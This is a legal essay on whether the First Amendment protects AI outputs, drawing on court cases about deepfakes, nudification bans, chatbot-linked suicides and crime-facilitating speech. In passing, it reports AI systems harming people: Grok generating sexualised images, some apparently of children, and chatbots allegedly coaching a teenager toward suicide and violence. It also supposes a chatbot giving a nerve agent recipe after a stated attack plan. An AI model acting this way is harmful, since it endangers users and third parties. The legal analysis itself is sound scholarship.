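Salib thinks this difficulty disappears if the output is nobody's protected speech, because there is then no protected speaker to chill. False answers also do little to help listeners find the truth, whereas a weapon recipe may at least be accurate, so in principle the case for rules against false outputs is even stronger than the case for rules against dangerous ones. Salib therefore expects rules against false outputs to have an "easy time" in court, as long as legislators are evenhanded and regulate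 factual claims rather than opinions.

This argument gives too little weight to users. As with explanations of chemistry, a company that had to pay for every error about politicians would probably stop its model from discussing them, and users would lose the true answers too. Separating facts from opinions would also be hard, because Hackenburg and colleagues' models made most of their claims on contested subjects, where a fact-checker's political views might affect the rating.

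### Election deepfakes in court

California tried to restrict false election material directly. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of her voice mocked her qualifications. Governor Newsom signed a law that banned maliciously spreading deceptive AI-made or altered images, video and audio of candidates close to an election. The law required parodies to carry a label so large that Kohls said it would fill his screen.

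In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge suspended most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The judge treated the law as content-based and applied strict scrutiny. The law went well beyond defamation because it covered material merely likely to hurt a candidate's chances. The judge also thought that candidates could answer fakes with their own speech. This works reasonably well for an obvious parody weeks before a vote, but it would work badly against a convincing fake that appeared the night before, or against a million private messages that the candidate never saw.

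A similar Minnesota law has survived so far. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused in February to suspend it while another challenge by Kohls continues. The court hasn't yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional. The version the legislature passed in 2023 covered anyone who spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the subject's consent and who "reasonably should know" it was a deepfake. Carelessness is enough to meet that standard, but *Sullivan* requires more for statements about public officials. Musk's social media company X has also sued, arguing that the law would make innocuous election-related speech a crime, according to Newsday.

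### Minnesota's ban on fake nudes

xAI's case against Minnesota's other deepfake law, the one on fake nudes, involves a clearer injury. The law covers images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe they show the subject's body, so they are falsehoods of a sort. But they can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake. One woman told legislators that a friend of 20 years had used a family photograph to make pornographic images of her, and had done the same to more than 80 other women. By one estimate, Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

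The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law regulates what a tool can do, and that any speech belongs to the users rather than xAI. It adds that xAI can't represent those users, because the company forbids them to make such images and has sued some who did. It also argues that the law is content-neutral because its purpose is to prevent harm.

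Salib makes a similar argument about dangerous outputs, based on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). In that case the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open because the city was worried about crime nearby, not about the films. The comparison is weak for fake nudes, because the harm comes from what the image shows. It works better for a nerve agent recipe, where the government is worried about the gas, not about what readers think of the instructions.

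Minnesota might win even under strict scrutiny, since by the state's account xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without the subject's consent. The dispute would then be about whether narrower measures would be enough. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) compares the ban with the federal Take It Down Act, which punishes people who publish such images and makes websites remove them. The state answers that an image takes seconds to make and is nearly impossible to remove once it spreads, and that more than half of victims don't know who made theirs. A government could defend a ban on weapon instructions by arguing likewise that punishment afterwards comes too late. xAI's best reply may be that the law's definition of "nudify" doesn't mention consent, so the ban may stop adults from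 altering pictures of themselves.

The courts have said little about these arguments. The district judge found that the balance of harms "tips steeply" towards the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The appeals court then suspended the law in an unexplained one-sentence order, as CBS News reported in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Other states therefore can't learn from the order what they may restrict.

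### Bigoted outputs and viewpoint discrimination

Salib thinks rules against racist and bigoted outputs are the least likely to survive. They risk viewpoint discrimination, which means restricting one side of an argument while leaving the other free. Courts almost never allow this.

The leading case began when teenagers burned a cross in a Black family's yard in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city prosecuted one of them under an ordinance against symbols that provoke anger on the basis of race, religion or gender. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that the ordinance covered only fighting words, which the government may ban. It still struck the ordinance down because the city had singled out fighting words on particular subjects and so favoured one side. Similarly, the government can make it a crime to threaten the president, but it can't punish only threats that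 criticise the president's policy on inner cities.

A year later, in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, the Court upheld longer sentences for attackers who choose their victims by race, because a beating isn't speech. The two cases suggest that a court might treat an AI system's rejection of job applicants because they are Black as conduct, even if the system delivers the decision in words, but treat a chatbot's essay defending segregation as speech, however repellent.

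Salib thinks rules against bigoted outputs are most likely to hold up in court if a model is treated as a tool, because the government could then defend the rules by pointing to the concrete harm they prevent, as in *Mitchell*. Treating the model as a speaker without rights, like the Marxist writer in *Kleindienst*, is less promising, because Salib doubts that courts would extend that decision to ordinary political views. A ban on nerve agent instructions, by contrast, doesn't require the government to take a side in a political argument.

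The severity of the harm does much less to justify government control here than it does with weapons. Even if a government proved that bigoted outputs together do enormous damage, *R.A.V.* would still stop it from silencing one side of an argument. The same principle protects people who want a chatbot to recognise more than two genders if a government tries to forbid it. In Salib's Uyghur example, the oppressor is the government, so giving governments more control over outputs would not help.

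Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems shows how hard it can be to separate decisions from views. It requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, but exempts efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that this would force it to make Grok promote the state's opinions on race. The exemption does favour one side of a political dispute, but a rule about whom a bank lends to looks more like the one in *Mitchell* than the one in *R.A.V.* xAI would have a much stronger case if Colorado used the law to control what Grok says when asked its view of affirmative action.

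## Whether a model's output is anyone's protected speech

When xAI objects to the laws in Colorado and Minnesota, it assumes that what Grok produces is protected speech. Salib denies this of general-purpose models, though not because their answers are unlike speech. Courts often ask whose speech something is, and Salib argues that a model's answers don't belong to anyone with First Amendment rights. The argument has four premises:

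1. A model's outputs don't communicate its maker's thoughts.
2. They don't communicate the user's thoughts.
3. The model itself has no constitutional rights.
4. A company's speech rights come from the people who make it up, so it can't claim protection for something that none of them could claim.

If all four claims are true, a model's answer to a question is not the speech of any protected speaker. Salib must also show that the strictest constitutional tests apply only when there is such a speaker. That step is easy to miss and is probably the weakest part of the argument.

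### What the company contributes

Salib compares language models with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. Its designer built the game to express a view about how ordinary people end up serving cruel governments. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. By contrast, the makers of a language model want it to be able to discuss almost anything, including subjects they know little about. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which probably nobody at OpenAI knows much about. Claude may name Paul as the best Beatle when everyone at Anthropic prefers George, and nobody would consider the product faulty for that.

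Companies train their models to give some kinds of answers rather than others, but Salib thinks this is like raising a child. Suppose a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl says she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand. The mother's teaching influenced what the girl said, but nobody would take the words as the mother's own.

The best objection is that choosing and arranging material can be expression even when others supply it. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade could exclude a gay group, although they let almost everyone else march and had no single message. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority said that social media companies also express themselves when they decide which posts to promote, label or remove. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that an AI company does the same when it picks training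 text, sets the model's values and decides what it should refuse. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the product.

*Moody* supports this less firmly than it first appears to. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had analysed the laws in the wrong way, so, as Barthold acknowledges, its remarks about feeds were not strictly necessary to the ruling. It also left open whether feeds are protected if they only give users whatever their behaviour suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked in a separate opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. A chatbot's answer also differs from the posts in a feed because no person has written it before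 it appears.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, favour protecting outputs but call the AI company's own free speech claim a hard question. An AI company sets up a model to produce reliable answers, much as a publisher sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reports. But companies do many things that affect what they say, such as hiring and firing, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of them.

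The first premise seems too broad. If a company trains its model to defend free trade whenever the subject comes up, those defenses convey the company's message. Salib considers a similar case, a model trained to hold Buddhist values, and replies that most of its answers will still be about things like the weather or mathematics. That's true, but a newspaper's editorials are protected even though it also prints weather reports.

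Editorial choice is a much weaker reason to protect weapon recipes. Barthold's examples of editorial choices include training models not to help people build illegal weapons. If those refusals express the company's judgement, a recipe that someone gets by jailbreaking the model goes against that judgement, and a law against the recipe would require the company to do what it was already trying to do. The company would have a stronger objection if the law required the model to refuse more related requests than the company wanted, or if the company had deliberately built a model to explain how to make nerve agents to anyone who asks.

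*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) applies the editorial argument to the model itself. People choose the training text, which is speech, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would represent the world differently from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. The paper argues that it doesn't matter that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either. The comparison is imperfect, since a CD player plays back the original song, while a model usually produces new text.

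Paradis treats the status of outputs as a mostly theoretical question, separate from the status of models, and thinks a law against generating instructions for illegal drugs or murder for hire "would have doctrinal support". A ban on nerve agent recipes might therefore survive even if Paradis is right about models.

### What the user contributes

Salib asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. The mistake wasn't Salib's, just as someone who asks a friend for a poem isn't responsible for the friend's errors. If the person who asked likes the poem and posts it online, it becomes that person's speech too. But a law about what models may produce applies before the user has read the answer or decided to repeat it.

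The law professor Cass Sunstein disagrees and regards the model as the user's instrument. Volokh and colleagues compare it to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have held that people have a right to film the police in public because the film will help them say something later. A model can likewise help people write what they publish. Salib partly agrees, describing a model that repeats a user's words exactly as a scribe, and suggests that safety laws could exempt such repetition because the user already has the information.

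Much ordinary use falls between the haiku and the scribe. If a woman writes a letter to her senator and asks a model to make it clearer, the result is mostly hers, even though she didn't choose every word. Salib's second premise doesn't fit her very well, but it does fit someone who asks for a nerve agent recipe, because that person wants to learn something new.

Salib says that a safety law could keep a model off the market for producing the formula of a new chemical weapon, yet leave its maker free to publish that formula on its own website, because producing a text is different from adopting it. Salib thinks a separate law against publishing the most dangerous outputs would probably survive too, but the government would have to defend it as a restriction on speech. So even if courts accepted all of Salib's argument, it would apply only to generating the formula, and stopping people from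 passing the formula on would raise the usual First Amendment problems.

### Models, cats and corporations

The third premise is the least controversial. In a 1983 case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners exhibited him for money, a federal appeals court remarked that a cat is not a person protected by the Bill of Rights. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that existing law might protect a sufficiently sophisticated machine, because such a machine could contribute to democratic culture and the search for truth. Salib answers that Belgians in Belgium can do both too, yet have no First Amendment rights. Extending rights to models would also raise strange questions, such as how many votes GPT-4 should get and whether each copy should get its own.

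Salib defends the fourth premise by explaining why companies have speech rights. Pastors who may publish an appeal for civil rights shouldn't lose that right by forming a company to print it, but it would be strange if forming the company gave them rights that none of them had before. Salib cites a 2020 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the foreign affiliates of American organisations had no First Amendment rights, because the foreigners who made them up had none.

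*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) makes this premise less secure. The Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence certain referendums. It said judges should ask whether a law restricts the kind of expression the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether corporations have rights of their own. A court taking that approach might protect a chatbot's explanation of a referendum because of its value to voters, without tracing it to a person.

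Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, goes further and says that courts have never required a human author, citing corporate speech, anonymous speech, fiction and video games. But people wrote all of these, even if some are unknown, and the executives in *Bellotti* knew what they wanted to tell voters. Courts haven't needed to require a human author because until recently almost every text had one.

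### Certainty and intent

*If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) describes two other arguments for the no-speech position, the view that a model's output is not any rights-holder's protected speech. In the first, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty", a speaker's knowledge of what they are saying. On their view, the output is not any human's speech because no human knows beforehand what the model will produce.

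This is simpler than asking whose thoughts an output expresses. It would presumably still protect a company's scripted replies, such as a crisis line number that appears whenever someone mentions suicide, because the company knows those words in advance. But it may leave too much unprotected. Barthold gives the example of Jackson Pollock, who didn't know exactly where the paint would land when he splattered it on a canvas. Pollock could look at the finished painting and decide whether to exhibit it, though, which a company doesn't do with each of a chatbot's answers. A better counterexample might be a radio station that broadcasts unscripted calls. The station doesn't know what the callers will say, yet a law controlling which opinions it broadcasts would plainly raise a First Amendment problem. However, the callers, unlike a model, have rights of their own.

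Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a general-purpose model has no intention to communicate, so its output isn't speech. Without speech, there is nothing for a listener to have a right to hear, and they conclude that users generally have a weak right to the outputs or none. They accept that a developer who directs a model to produce a particular message may be speaking, but they argue that adding a minor filter doesn't turn everything the model produces into speech.

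Salib doesn't rely on the claim, made by other scholars, that outputs aren't speech. Salib replies that models can solve problems that weren't in their training text, so they do more than parrot it, and that nobody understands consciousness well enough to say what a model lacks. Salib is content to treat outputs as the speech of a speaker without rights, because readers can learn from the outputs either way.

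That seems wiser, because people can have a strong interest in information that nobody intended to communicate. An air pollution sensor has no intentions, but a government that forbade residents to look at the readings would still be interfering with their ability to find out what was happening in their city and to complain about it. Even if a chatbot isn't a speaker because it lacks intent, that alone doesn't entitle the government to control what people learn from it.

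### The right to read the answer

Volokh and colleagues think the best case for protection starts from the people who read the outputs. Readers use what a chatbot tells them to decide how to vote and what to believe, whether or not anyone is expressing themselves through it. Dead people have no constitutional rights, but banning Aristotle's works would still violate the rights of living readers. Volokh and colleagues add that the Supreme Court has relied heavily on the interests of listeners when protecting advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda. These precedents are useful, but few involve listeners alone. Even a ban on Aristotle would also restrict publishers and booksellers, who do have rights.

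The closest precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont objected to having to request his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's rights, and didn't rely on any right of the Chinese sender. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan said explicitly that the Constitution protects a right to receive publications.

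Salib thinks *Lamont* was mainly about privacy, because the law made people tell the government that they wanted to read communist literature. The Court did worry that this would deter people from asking for it. But the case is still a problem for Salib's argument, because the law targeted material from a sender with no clear First Amendment rights, and the Court applied nothing like the lenient test that Salib proposes.

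Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), which concerned a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of having an obscene book in his shop. The law applied even if a bookseller didn't know what was in the book. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because a bookseller under such a law would stock only what he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. An AI company can't read its model's answers before customers do, so making it pay for every bad one would similarly reduce the public's access to lawful answers.

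But *Smith* left states free to punish booksellers who know what they are selling. A company whose testers have seen its model explain a nerve agent likewise knows that the model can do this, even if it can't predict which customer will get the explanation. *Smith* is therefore a better argument against liability without fault than against a rule requiring companies to test their models and fix the problems they find.

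### How weak the weaker tests are

Salib accepts that listeners have rights, but thinks those rights are weak when the speaker has none. The main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, in which American academics wanted to hear Mandel, a Belgian Marxist. A statute barred foreigners who advocated communist doctrines from entering the country unless the Attorney General made an exception. He refused to make one, saying that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier visit. The Supreme Court held that the government needed only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, and declined to look behind that reason or weigh it against the academics' interest in hearing him.

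Sunstein thinks the government won because courts usually defer to it on immigration. Salib replies with two other cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) the Court stopped the government from deporting a foreign-born union organiser over his alleged communist ties. He was already in the United States and so had speech rights, which Salib thinks explains why he won and Mandel's hosts lost. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. Prisoners had no right to give such interviews, so only the listeners' interest remained, and a substantial reason was enough to override it.

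These cases don't fully answer Sunstein. Immigration law usually treats a resident facing deportation better than a foreigner asking to come in, which could explain the difference between *Bridges* and *Kleindienst* without any theory about listeners. *Pell* had nothing to do with immigration, but courts also defer to prison officials, and the prisoners could still write to journalists. In *Kleindienst*, the government kept a man out of the country, but his books stayed on sale. Someone typing a question at home is in a position more like Lamont's. Barthold calls *Kleindienst* "a wash" and leaves it off a list of cases that support the right to receive information. The omission favors Barthold's argument, since *Kleindienst* is the decision that most clearly helps the other side.

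Salib's alternative is to treat a model as a tool for speaking, like a loudspeaker or a theatre, so that regulating it would trigger intermediate scrutiny. The precedent is *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres*, which concerned a zoning rule for adult cinemas. The Court treated the rule as content-neutral because of its purpose, even though officials had to know what kind of films a cinema showed. Officials enforcing a ban on weapon recipes would similarly have to read the model's outputs.

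A weakness of the analogy is that a recipe is dangerous because of what its reader learns, while the trouble around an adult cinema doesn't depend on anyone in the audience learning how to commit a crime. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the leading opinion said that listeners' reactions to speech are not the kind of side effect that *Renton* was about. A court could distinguish being offended by a message, which was the issue in *Boos*, from using instructions to make a poison, but it would have to extend *Renton* to do so.

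Treating a model as a tool doesn't guarantee the easier test either. Salib lists paper and ink among the tools for speech. Barthold recalls that Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink used by large newspapers. The state told the Supreme Court that it was regulating supplies, not speech. The Court struck down the tax in 1983 because a state needs an especially strong justification to single out the press. A general rule such as a fire code is much easier to defend. A law about weapon recipes is somewhere in between, since it singles out language models, but because of a danger unrelated to journalism or politics.

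### *Garcia* and the cases after it

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after talking for months with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for negligence and for selling a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds.

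Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. That right helped the company only if the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. She thought the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about whether a human makes an expressive choice when decisions are left to a model. The company could have raised the issue again later in the case.

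Barthold objects that the ruling ignores both the listener and the company's choices in building the product. Barthold thinks the First Amendment protects a model's output if a human made some choice at any point in producing it and the result is expressive. Calling a chatbot a product doesn't avoid the First Amendment, Barthold argues, because books are products too, and a book isn't defective just because its message upsets someone. This is a good reply to a claim based on the chatbot's opinions, but a weaker one to a claim about how the company designed the service, such as a failure to check users' ages.

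The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Some may be able to avoid the issue. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A judge who agreed could end the case without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

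Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google, alleging that its AI tools produced false statements about him. Google failed to get the suit dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving the knowledge or recklessness that *Sullivan* requires. If outputs had no protection, a state could let people like Starbuck win without that proof.

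### Telling a person's words from a machine's

Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has a practical objection to the no-speech position. If the law protects human words but not machine words, somebody has to tell them apart, and the text rarely shows which is which. OpenAI withdrew its detection tool in 2023 because it was inaccurate. Researchers have found that such tools are especially likely to mistake the work of non-native English speakers for a machine's. Even a perfect detector couldn't tell whether a person had read the text, agreed with it and decided to publish it as their own, which is what matters to Salib.

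Branum worries that governments and websites would instead check whether a real person controls each account. The company World says it has scanned the irises of nearly 18 million people for this purpose. A state might require everyone who posts on a large website to pass such a check, and argue that the burden on human speakers is only a side effect of controlling unprotected machine text. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2025, when it applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before viewing online pornography. Requiring checks for posting would reduce people's ability to speak anonymously, which the Court has long protected.

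This is a serious objection to applying the no-speech position across the internet. It is much weaker against a law regulating what OpenAI lets ChatGPT produce, because everyone knows where ChatGPT's answers come from. Branum acknowledges that rules for a known chatbot provider needn't raise the problem.

### Danger as a motive

None of Salib's four premises mentions danger, and they are no more true of a nerve agent recipe than of a bedtime story. The danger of some outputs explains why people want to conclude that a model's output is no one's protected speech, but it doesn't support that conclusion.

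Salib mostly separates the dangers of outputs from the question of who is speaking. Atkinson and colleagues also argue that protecting outputs would harm society by making powerful models harder to regulate. Judges sometimes consider consequences when the law is unclear, so this argument has some relevance. But they would also have to consider the consequences of withholding protection, which would fall mainly on harmless outputs, since nearly all outputs are harmless. Lyons mentions a patient who asks about a diagnosis and a tenant who asks about her legal rights. The no-speech position would weaken the protection of the answers they get, even though neither question involves weapons.

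Someone worried only about weapon recipes could argue instead that such recipes deserve less protection because of what they help people do. That argument would not affect the patient or the tenant, but it would also apply to a recipe written by a human chemist.

Defenders of AI speech can make the same mistake in reverse. Barthold asks progressives to imagine Donald Trump controlling chatbots' outputs, and conservatives to imagine the government imposing the politics of Google's image generator. These are good reasons to want outputs protected, but they don't show that anyone is speaking.

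Salib replies to the worry about harmless outputs by pointing out that the weaker tests still forbid arbitrary censorship. The government couldn't use "wildly overbroad laws" to serve unimportant goals. In Lawfare, Salib and two other law professors, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, argued that courts should have stopped California officials if they had misused SB 1047, for example by rejecting every company's safety certificate without reading it or deliberately setting standards that nobody could meet. They also agreed that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government "would be rightfully struck down". It is less certain that Salib's tests would produce that result.

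### An order to praise the president

Suppose Congress orders every chatbot to praise the president whenever a user asks about the government. China already has similar rules, which, according to Paradis, require AI systems to adhere to "socialist core values" and prohibit outputs that damage the national image.

If outputs are protected speech, the order fails easily. It makes companies deliver a political message and denies users an honest answer, and the government has no compelling interest in flattering its leader. The order also fails if models are treated as tools for speech, because even intermediate scrutiny requires a purpose unrelated to suppressing expression, and the order's only purpose is to suppress expression.

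The *Kleindienst* test is less reliable. Flattery isn't a legitimate reason, but the government's lawyers would give a different one. They might say that foreign enemies are manipulating chatbots to undermine confidence in the president during a war. Salib says that courts should reject pretexts. In *Kleindienst*, however, the Court refused to look behind the government's stated reason, even though the statute singled out one political doctrine. To stop the order, judges would have to apply the test more strictly than the Court did. They might do so if they shared Salib's doubt that *Kleindienst* extends to ordinary political views.

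Atkinson and colleagues' theory provides even less protection, because it gives users little or no right to the outputs. Companies might still have a defence if the government forced them to deliver its praise. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. The state was making him display the motto, even though nobody thought he had written it, and the companies could make the same complaint. But if Congress only forbade chatbots to criticise the president, the companies wouldn't be delivering anyone's message. If the missing criticism was never speech, it's hard to say whose rights the law would violate. A theory that can't explain what is wrong with such a law has probably left out something important about listeners.

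Full protection wouldn't prevent every order of this kind either. In July 2025 President Trump ordered that models used by the federal government avoid "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Barthold thinks this may be constitutional, because the government can choose its own messages. A president could perhaps make a federal agency's chatbot flattering, even if courts decide that ChatGPT's output is protected speech.

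Intermediate scrutiny gives the best results for someone who wants to ban weapon recipes without letting the government ban criticism. Strict scrutiny might not allow the buffer zone, and the *Kleindienst* test might not stop the order about the president. But a court can't choose a test just for its convenient results. It would need a reason to treat a recipe like one of Renton's cinemas, even though the recipe is dangerous because of what it tells the reader.

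## What existing law says about information that helps people do great harm

Courts may eventually decide that a model's outputs are protected speech. The government could still punish some of that speech, because the First Amendment has never protected everything people say to help someone commit a crime. But most existing rules depend on what the speaker knew or wanted, and an AI company usually doesn't know about a dangerous answer when its model gives it.

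### Why a recipe isn't incitement

At a rally in 1964, Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

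Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and gets an accurate answer. The answer doesn't urge anyone to attack, and nobody at the company wants an attack. Any attack would also be weeks or months away, because the user would still have to find the ingredients and make the agent. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court threw out the conviction of an antiwar protester who had told a crowd that they would take the street later, because his words were at most a call to break the law at some indefinite time. Finally, almost nobody who reads about nerve agents goes on to use one. With millions of users, it may become likely that somebody will, but the same is true of a textbook that sells enough copies.

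The test suits instructions poorly because the Court designed it for persuasion. If a speaker urges a crowd to riot next month, people in the crowd have time to reconsider. A recipe is most useful to someone who has already decided to attack, and delay only gives that person time to gather the ingredients.

Some chatbot conversations come closer to incitement. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes a father who is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini model coached his son through a series of violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide. Words that press a user to act at once could meet the imminence requirement, but a prosecutor would still have to identify a person who intended the violence.

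### Helping someone commit a crime

A person who tells a burglar the combination of a safe can be guilty of the burglary, even though they only spoke. The law calls this aiding and abetting. Under the general federal statute, the helper must intend the crime to succeed and must know what the crime is while they can still back out.

The helper can't use free speech as a defence, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to criminal conduct. The usual authority is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice drivers in Kansas City picketed a company to make it stop selling to non-union pedlars. The picketing was peaceful and the signs were truthful, but an agreement to stop the sales would have broken the state's antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld an order forbidding the picketing.

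The First Amendment exception for speech integral to criminal conduct needs a limit, or Congress could use it to ban any speech. It could make it a crime to explain nerve agents and then argue that every explanation was integral to that crime. So the speech must help someone commit a separate crime, such as murder. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration only after narrowing it to people who purposely solicit or assist specific illegal acts. Judges might narrow a general ban on dangerous AI outputs in the same way, and it would then cover almost nothing an ordinary AI company does.

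The Court took a similar view of passive help in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group recruit on their sites. The companies knew the group used their services, but the Court unanimously held that this wasn't enough to make them the group's accomplices. Tone, who works for the free speech organisation FIRE, thinks the decision protects AI developers whose only fault is doing too little to prevent harm.

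That comparison is fairly good, but Twitter passed on posts that terrorists had written, and its software treated them like any other posts. A language model writes a new answer for the person who asks. That looks more like active help, although it doesn't show that anyone at the company knew what the person was planning. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court interpreted an antiterrorism statute rather than the First Amendment, so Congress could change the rule by amending the statute.

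### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired him, hoping to inherit the money Trevor had received for a medical injury that disabled him. Perry had bought *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* from Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Colorado, and followed its instructions closely.

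The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it had known and intended that they would use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. Paladin argued, and the trial judge agreed, that the Constitution still protected the book because it didn't incite anyone to imminent violence.

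In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court reversed the decision. It held that *Brandenburg* protects arguing for lawbreaking in the abstract but does not protect a publisher who deliberately gives murderers detailed instructions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before the trial, paying the families several million dollars and withdrawing the book.

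Paladin's admissions made the case much easier for the families. The appeals court said that a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book itself, since it was addressed directly to would-be killers and had little obvious use for anybody else. News organisations had warned that the families' theory could make them liable for crimes that imitated their reports. In response, the court distinguished publishers who merely foresee or know that someone might misuse information from those who want it misused.

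Most AI companies are in that position because they sell general-purpose models and train them to refuse requests like Perry's. *Rice* would apply more easily to someone who trained a model on weapons manuals and advertised it to extremists. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) points out that some developers boast that their models are "uncensored". That wouldn't prove the same intent, because novelists and security researchers also have reasons to want a model that never refuses.

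### Congress's law on teaching people to make weapons

Congress took a similar approach in 1999, when it passed a law on bomb-making instructions, now section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. The law makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. Each offence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Weapons of mass destruction include chemical and biological weapons, so the law covers nerve agent recipes.

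Because of these conditions, a chemist can publish an accurate account of explosives even if some readers will probably be terrorists. The law is therefore fairly easy to defend against a First Amendment challenge but can be hard to enforce. In 2003 Rodney Coronado, an animal rights activist who had been to prison for arson, gave a public talk in San Diego. Someone in the audience asked how he had made his incendiary device, and he explained. Prosecutors charged him under the 1999 law, but the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. He later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day.

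Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to gas a train, and the chatbot supplies a recipe. A human chemist who did that would be guilty of the second offence. But a company normally commits a crime like this only through an employee who has the required knowledge, and perhaps no employee saw the conversation.

The legal position changes once an employee reads the conversation. A shooting victim's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that it routes conversations in which it detects plans to harm others to a small team, which can ban the user and report an imminent threat to the police. If a reviewer saw the user's plan and let the chatbot go on helping, prosecutors would have a much better case. A law that depends on knowledge can therefore penalise companies that review conversations and protect those that never do. Congress could remove the incentive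 not to look by requiring companies to check for obvious danger signs, but users would lose some privacy.

### Information that also has good uses

Eugene Volokh named this class of communication in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Crime-facilitating speech makes it easier for someone else to commit a crime, whether or not the speaker wants that. It includes *Hit Man*, but also a chemistry textbook, a thriller with a realistic poisoning, and a newspaper report that a city's reservoir has no guards.

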